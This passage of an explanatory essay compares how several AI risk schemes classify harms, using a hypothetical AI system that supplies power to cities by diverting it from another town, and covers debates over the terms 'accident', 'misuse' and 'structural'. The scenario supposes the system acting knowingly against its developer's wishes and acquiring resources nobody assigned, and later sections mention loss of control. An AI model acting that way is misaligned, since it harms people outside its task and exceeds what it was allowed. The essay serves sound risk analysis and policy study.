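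### One diverted power supply

The system from the HSToday article shows how much the classification depends on the scheme. Suppose a company puts it in charge of supplying power to several cities, and it does so by diverting power from a town elsewhere, which loses electricity. Suppose also that the company released it before finishing its tests because a rival was about to launch a similar product. The schemes classify the diversion and the early release as follows.

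| Scheme | The diverted power | The early release |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Accident caused by a wrong objective | No place |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Structure |
| Bailey and Kilian | Misaligned objectives | No place |
| Kilian and colleagues | Agential risk | Structural risk |
| Clarke | No place, unless it leads to a lasting loss of control | Erosion of values, if it is part of a wider pattern |
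| Dafoe, 2022 | Control, alignment and political order | Erosion of values |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment or mistake | Structural risk, if one company's caution would not have helped |

Amodei and colleagues would call the blackout a negative side effect. The company specified an objective that covered only its own cities, so the system did not account for harm to anyone else. A policymaker who accepts this reading would fund research on better objectives and require tests that look for damage outside the task. The example of the button that cuts off power to a million homes is a warning that in 2016 nobody yet had a good general measure of such damage. This reading would not lead the policymaker to ask why the company had hurried.

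Zwetsloot and Dafoe would ask what would have happened if the company had waited. If its rival had gone ahead, some other town might have lost its power instead, so advice to one company would achieve little. They would look to legislatures, agencies and courts for rules that bind every supplier, such as a minimum period of testing or liability for blackouts. But the policymaker would learn less about the machine from their accident category. Interpretability and robustness, the remedies they mentioned, help most when a system misunderstands its surroundings or meets new circumstances, and this system may have understood its surroundings very well.

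Bailey and Kilian's distinction is most useful here for the engineers who run the grid. A backup controller protects cities from a crash, but not from a misaligned system that is still running. The company might not notice anything wrong, because its own customers all have electricity and the people who know are in the dark town. An official who took the distinction seriously would require monitoring of the whole grid and would keep such systems away from the main controls until researchers could detect unwanted subgoals. However, the early release doesn't fit the scheme, because the article's structural category covers only how AI shapes its environment. The later paper by Kilian and colleagues restored the other half, how the environment shapes AI, so both facts fit there.

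Clarke's scheme gives an energy regulator almost nothing to do, because a blackout in one town is far from an existential catastrophe. An official responsible for long-term risk might still treat the diversion as early evidence that AI systems acquire resources nobody assigned to them. That official would want to hear about such incidents and know how capable the systems were.

In his chapter, Dafoe advised starting with the externality, the harm a decision does to people outside it, and then checking whether any existing body has the territory, legal powers, expertise and influence to deal with it. Here the harm falls on the dark town, so a regulator answerable only to the supplied cities would be the wrong body, and a regional or national one might be right. The comparison with political control adds tools for supervising a powerful organisation, such as audits and protection for employees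 who report incomplete testing.

DeepMind's test requires investigators to find out what the system had learned. If it had no information about the town's needs, the blackout was a mistake, much like the paper's example of an AI agent that burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Better data and a shield that blocks unsafe transfers would help. If the system's internal activity represented the blackout and it went ahead anyway, against its developer's wishes, it was misaligned. The remedies would be closer supervision, tighter limits on what it can control, and retraining. If an operator had asked the system for the town's power, against the developer's wishes, the blackout was misuse.

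The test is hard for a policymaker to apply after the event because the evidence is inside a trained model, and Shah and colleagues admitted that interpretability could not yet reliably reveal a system's reasoning. A regulator who wanted to use their categories would at least have to make companies keep the model, its training records and its logs, which accident investigators would need anyway. Changing the company's conduct would also have prevented this blackout, so the early release counts as structural only if competition would have caused much the same harm through another supplier.

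Chin describes a risk along seven dimensions instead of assigning it to a single category. These include whether anyone intended it, whether the AI succeeded or failed at what it was doing, and whether a person or the AI was acting. The diversion was unintentional and came from a competent system acting by itself. Unintended harm calls for accountability and analysis of causes, competent systems call for tests of dangerous capabilities, and systems acting by themselves call for rules that make the activity of AI agents visible. This gives an official a longer list of things to do, but not much help in deciding which to do first.

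Where misalignment is placed also affects whether an official notices that a remedy for one risk can worsen another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will do it for malicious people too. Aligning the power system with its operator would stop the unwanted diversion, but the operator could then order it to cut off a rival's city. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. To reduce the risk of misuse, they recommend robustness, methods of controlling AI systems and especially good governance.

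## Who objected to the split, and on what grounds?

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that accounts of AI risk should cover structure as well as accident and misuse. Within four years, people who accepted their argument were objecting to how others discussed AI risk. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone thought readers had mistaken structure, a way of looking at risks, for a kind of risk. Machine learning researcher David Krueger thought that accident and misuse still dominated discussion and that these categories placed too little responsibility on developers. AI ethics scholars objected to the split less directly, since most of them were responding to other texts.

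### A perspective that became a category

In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone wrote that structural risk is "first and foremost" a perspective rather than a fixed list of risks. Because one can look for bad incentives behind any risk, they thought it made no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk from AI is structural, or how much priority structural risk deserves.

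Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe in ten ways, and that bad incentives would contribute to eight of them, careless engineering to five and malice to three. The shares would be 80, 50 and 30 percent, which add up to 160 percent because some of the catastrophes have more than one cause, so nobody could use them to divide a research budget.

Clarke and Whittlestone suggested asking instead how much structural causes matter for a particular risk, and how much changing incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. People were already asking the sort of question they objected to, as in the discussion prompt in Ngo's alignment course. A student who counted only harms without malice or incompetence as structural would have worried much less about structure than one who counted every harm with bad incentives behind it.

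The two writers still found it useful to group some risks, using categories from the Lawfare article. One category is AI risks with structural causes. It includes the Uber crash, although they thought the engineers' incompetence also played a part. It also includes mass misinformation, if researchers release a language model for the prestige of publishing and other people then abuse it. Other examples are scenarios in which companies and armies gradually hand control to AI systems because they would otherwise fall behind. These scenarios require no malice or incompetence.

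The other group is non-AI risks partly caused by AI, where the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. It includes the nuclear, privacy and monopoly examples from the Lawfare article. The two writers added others, such as AI speeding up biotechnology research whose results somebody might use to do great damage.

Clarke and Whittlestone meant these groups to overlap with accident and misuse. Their grouping helps policymakers by separating two jobs. Preventing another Uber crash requires changing the pressures on AI developers. The people best placed to prevent a nuclear war or a monopoly, such as naval planners and competition authorities, may have nothing to do with developing AI.

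Zwetsloot and Dafoe were partly responsible for the confusion. They introduced their idea by mentioning "other kinds of risk" that did not fit the accident and misuse categories, so readers could easily take structure for a third kind. In November 2019 *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, by Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, still called for a "structural approach" to complement policies aimed at individuals. By December 2022 *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* listed "accident, misuse, and structural risks" side by side and cited the Lawfare article for the last. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper on a danger that arises from people misusing AI tools, has the subtitle "A Structural AI Risk", which treats structural risks as countable. In 2025 Shah and colleagues called structural risks "a much bigger category".

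The change from perspective to category wasn't gradual everywhere. Jeffrey Ding was teaching structure as a category to his Oxford students in the same month that Schim van der Loeff and colleagues were recommending it as an approach. A category is also more convenient, because a report can give structural risks a chapter and a funder can give them a budget, while a perspective has to be applied throughout.

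Because of this objection, accident, misuse and structure cannot be treated as exclusive shares of a total. Structural risk can still serve as a looser category, because Clarke and Whittlestone admitted that some risks are neither accident nor misuse. They also allowed defining structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important, provided one said so and accepted vague boundaries. Clarke later lost interest in the distinction. Replying to a reader, Clarke wrote that it mostly added unnecessary abstraction, and that the main thing to remember was that harm can come from malice, incompetence, incentives or, often, a complicated mixture.

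### Does "accident" excuse anyone?

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, recommended Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer. But he also wrote that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, the kind of statement they had advised against. By this he meant that he expected companies to deploy AI recklessly and ignore the harm to outsiders, as he thought happens by default with any such unregulated technology. He compared the result to climate change.

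He objected to the terms themselves. "Accident", he thought, suggests something nobody could have predicted, which absolves researchers and companies who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "Misuse" suggests a villain who set out to do harm and succeeded. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. Neither term covers harm caused in this way. He asked people to stop drawing the distinction without caveats.

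Krueger was dismayed that so few people saw the problem this way, even among those who worried about AI. The comments on his post suggest that unfamiliarity with the term "structural" was one reason. One reader asked where it came from, having seen only "systemic" in the related literature. Another had learned it from the Lawfare article, a reading in the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum.

Much of the discussion concerned what "accident" means in ordinary English. Rohin Shah thought that when a company releases a product, the word tends to assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. He agreed with Krueger about situations that don't involve releasing a product. Krueger called Shah's argument a good point, but worried that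 people who hear "accident" will conclude that developers need only be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

The Boeing case supports both men's arguments. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and three co-authors, describes how business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new subsystem. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem had already performed well in a military tanker. It worked differently in important ways in the 737 MAX, and nobody told the pilots. One can blame Boeing for all of this and still expect another manufacturer under the same pressure to do something similar.

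Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had a practical reason for keeping the distinction. He worried that an AI system might kill everyone even though the people who switched it on didn't want that. He found that newcomers assume he means a deliberate catastrophe, however often he corrects them, so he needed a short way to tell the two apart. He also denied that "accident" excuses anybody, since the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Another commenter replied that road safety specialists are giving up the word because it does reduce blame.

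Krueger answered that "a known side-effect is not an accident". He also objected that defining an accident as anything the people who pressed "run" didn't want assumes a single system. Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are a poor pair of categories for extinction risk. He imagined a war in which both countries use very powerful AI and humanity dies in the crossfire, though neither side is a "bad actor". Zwetsloot and Dafoe had made a similar point in 2019 using the example of the railways of 1914.

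Published definitions support Krueger only in part. Amodei and colleagues attributed accidents to the poor design of AI systems, and poor design is usually somebody's fault. Dafoe's 2020 essay limited the word to harm that developers could in principle have foreseen or prevented, which is nearly the opposite of how Krueger understood it. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes accidents as failures that occur despite developers' good intentions and "reasonable safety practices". Its example is the Mariner 1 spacecraft, which crashed because of a missing hyphen. The same passage criticises AI developers for often following the motto "move fast and break things". Harm from such carelessness would not be an accident under that definition, nor would it be misuse.

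Krueger later explained that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as a dichotomy, and he made an exception for writers who also mention structural risk. His argument therefore gives people who name only accident and misuse a strong reason to add the third category. Even with all three categories, a gap remains. A company with no serious rivals might knowingly risk other people's lives for enormous likely profits, though competition isn't forcing it to and it doesn't want anyone to die. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broad definition of misuse, which covers any unethical use, might just include this company, but most later writers narrowed misuse to deliberate harm.

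### Degrees of blame

One reader of Clarke and Whittlestone's post suggested borrowing the law's distinctions, which grade responsibility by what a person wanted and knew. Krueger included a slide on these distinctions in his own post, adapting it from one by Henry Ashton. Someone who intends a harm wants it to happen. Someone with oblique intent wants something else but knows the harm will follow. A reckless person knows it might follow, and a negligent person doesn't know but should. In a true accident, nobody could have expected the person to know.

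This ladder is much finer than the 2019 category of accident, which covers recklessness, negligence and true accidents alike, as long as nobody intended the system's behavior. But it may be a poor way to address the people who build AI. Rob Bensinger, another commenter on Krueger's post, predicted that a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" would think "I don't feel 'reckless' at my day job" and stop listening. He preferred to focus on the AI system's properties. He objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

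The ladder also leaves out structure, because it grades one person or company at a time. If ten companies each take a small risk under pressure from the others, a court might find all of them slightly negligent or none of them negligent, and the combined danger could be large either way.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell included this case in *TASRA* (2023), a classification of risks to whole societies. The classification is a decision tree, modeled on the fault trees that safety engineers use to check that they have considered every way a system can fail. Its branches depend on accountability: whose actions led to the risk, whether those people were unified, and whether they acted deliberately.

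If no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology, the risk is one of diffused responsibility, for which they cited Zwetsloot and Dafoe. If one institution is responsible, there are five possibilities: the technology may have a bigger impact than its makers expected, it may have a worse one, its makers may be indifferent to the harm, criminals may turn it into a weapon, or states may do so.

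Critch and Russell illustrated most of these with invented stories. In one about diffused responsibility, employers use a free algorithm to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some steal to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and the new arrests make its next predictions worse for people like them. In the story about indifference, a company's automated testing system finds that the company gains users when its users create problems for one another. Some employees complain, but the business is making a lot of money. An outside audit finds no evidence of wrongdoing because nobody can interpret the system.

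The legal ladder, the three-way split and the decision tree can be compared using the earlier example of the AI system that supplies its company's cities by diverting power from a town elsewhere.

| Degree of blame | What the company wanted or knew | Three-way split | Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | It wanted the town to lose power | Misuse | Weaponisation |
| Oblique intent | It knew the town would lose power, and wanted only to supply its cities | Misuse, if that includes any unethical use | Indifference |
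| Recklessness | It knew the town might lose power | Accident | Indifference |
| Negligence | It should have known | Accident | Worse than expected |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected it to know | Accident under the 2019 definition, perhaps nothing under Dafoe's of 2020 | Worse than expected |

Krueger's selfish developer has no clear place in the three-way split but belongs under indifference. Using that category requires first deciding whether one institution is mainly responsible, and people often disagree about that. An investigator who blamed Boeing's managers would call the 737 MAX a case of indifference, while one who blamed competition with Airbus might call it diffused responsibility.

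Critch and Russell recognized that a complete classification isn't necessarily useful, so they defended theirs by the remedies it suggests. They proposed to address diffused responsibility with regulators who would classify and test algorithms as the US Food and Drug Administration does food and drugs, and with an institution able to monitor how the world's algorithms interact. They wanted to address indifference with industry standards, outside audits and systems that an auditor can understand. Distinguishing the two is useful to a government because auditing each company separately won't reveal a danger that arises only between them.

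### Harm from systems that do their job

Scholars of AI ethics and accountability usually start from harm that has already happened, much of it caused by systems doing roughly what their owners wanted. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and others, describes an American model that selected high-risk patients for extra care, using their past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Because of inequalities in American society, Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers missed this even though they had been explicitly concerned about bias.

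Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe gave another example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. Netflix exposed private viewing records in a contest to improve its film recommendations, and subscribers sued. American law protects such records unusually well, and Raji and Dobbe doubted that the company would have been as willing to compromise without that legal responsibility. They also included harm done in making AI systems, such as the poor pay of people who label disturbing images, or the collection of millions of faces to train facial recognition.

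Amodei and colleagues had defined an accident by comparing what a system did with what its designer intended. Raji and Dobbe objected that this assumes a benevolent designer. A company may know that its product harms people with less money or influence and go ahead anyway.

On this view, "misuse" can also put blame on the wrong person. When machines in early factories injured workers, the owners and designers blamed the workers for misusing the machines. Engineers later adopted the principle of building in safeguards, so that an operator couldn't proceed without taking the safe step. *Unsafe at any AUC* compares blaming those workers to a hospital having a nurse check a chatbot's advice and then blaming the nurse for missing an error. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Prosecutors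 charged the operator in the Uber crash with negligent homicide.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied this sort of criticism to the first full International AI Safety Report, whose three groups of risk follow the same pattern as the 2019 split. He objected to calling the results of foreseeable malfunctions "unintended harms". He also criticised its writers for not considering whether their lists of risks were complete or explaining how they chose what to include.

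Few of these texts deal with the 2019 split itself. Raji and Dobbe criticised Amodei and colleagues' accident category and did not discuss misuse or structure as categories. Kroll and his co-authors responded to technical approaches to AI safety in general. *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) calls for more attention to "structural factors", but uses the term for oppressive institutions and unequal power, not for incentives that push careful people towards harm.

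Schim van der Loeff and colleagues, who worked at the London company Cervest, adopted the split nine months after it appeared. They thought AI ethics writing focused too much on holding individuals accountable. In their main example, an AI system accurately predicts that in five years the maize harvest will fall by 20 percent in a region that grows a tenth of the world's supply. Prices rise and growers hoard their stocks. In another version, a strong country with failing land has a reason to seize a weaker neighbour's fields. Nobody misuses the system in either version, and Schim van der Loeff and colleagues concluded that no individual is accountable for this kind of harm.

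Their own remedy casts doubt on this. They suggested that the company might share its forecasts only with appropriate people and on certain conditions. If that would help, the company could reduce the harm, and the public could reasonably hold it responsible for not doing so. Calling a harm "structural" can lead people to stop looking for a responsible person too early. Zwetsloot and Dafoe took the same risk when they listed segregation among the outcomes that can arise without anyone necessarily wanting them. Segregation can arise that way, but legislators in the American South wanted it and wrote it into law.

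Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw legal liability as a remedy for structural pressure. It is also an answer to the question of who is responsible, though they didn't present it as one. Liability makes a particular company pay for the harm it does, and the prospect of paying changes the incentives of every other company. A court that holds Boeing responsible can therefore also reduce the pressure on its competitors to cut corners.

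The ethics critique thus limits what the split can be used for, but doesn't refute it as an account of causes. Knowing that a harm was structural doesn't show who could have prevented it or who profited. The critique is a stronger objection to later schemes that replaced misuse with malicious use. Those schemes may have no category for a company that knowingly harms a few of its customers with a product that works perfectly, because the harm involves no malice or malfunction and may be too small to count as systemic.

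*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a test that avoids this problem. The person classifying an incident first states in one clause what the provider offers the system for, then decides whether the harm came from that use or from misuse. Harm from errors, bias or bad design counts as harm within the intended purpose, so a system can cause it without breaking down. For misuse, the classifier also records whether the organisation that deployed the system, a user or an outsider misused it. The test doesn't settle whether the provider should have foreseen the misuse, which the study treats as a question for lawyers.

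### Two fields that seldom answer each other

Ethics scholars may have ignored the split because they seldom engage with safety research. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety research. They had a language model score each paper for how seriously it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the ideas of both. By this measure, 95.4 percent of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field, although some mentioned it in passing. Of the remaining 163, 72 set the two fields' concerns side by side while barely connecting them, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject it.

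The main figure somewhat overstates the gap, since a paper on noisy training data has little reason to discuss justice. The scores are also approximate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers, and at first their scores agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons persuaded them. Their collection doesn't cover online forums, where Krueger, Shah and Byrnes had their argument.

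The study helps explain why the two sides object to different things. Ethics papers mainly treat governance as a way to assign liability and hold people accountable, while safety papers focus more on keeping systems robust and reliable throughout their lives. The word "accident" is therefore likely to make an ethics scholar ask who is liable and a safety researcher ask what failed.

The fields largely agree about competition. In each of the three groups that engaged with the other field, 13 to 16 percent of papers discussed how a race makes safety a collective problem. Most of these papers accept that competition weakens precautions, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had argued. They disagree mainly about whether cooperation between developers and states can be made credible and enforceable.
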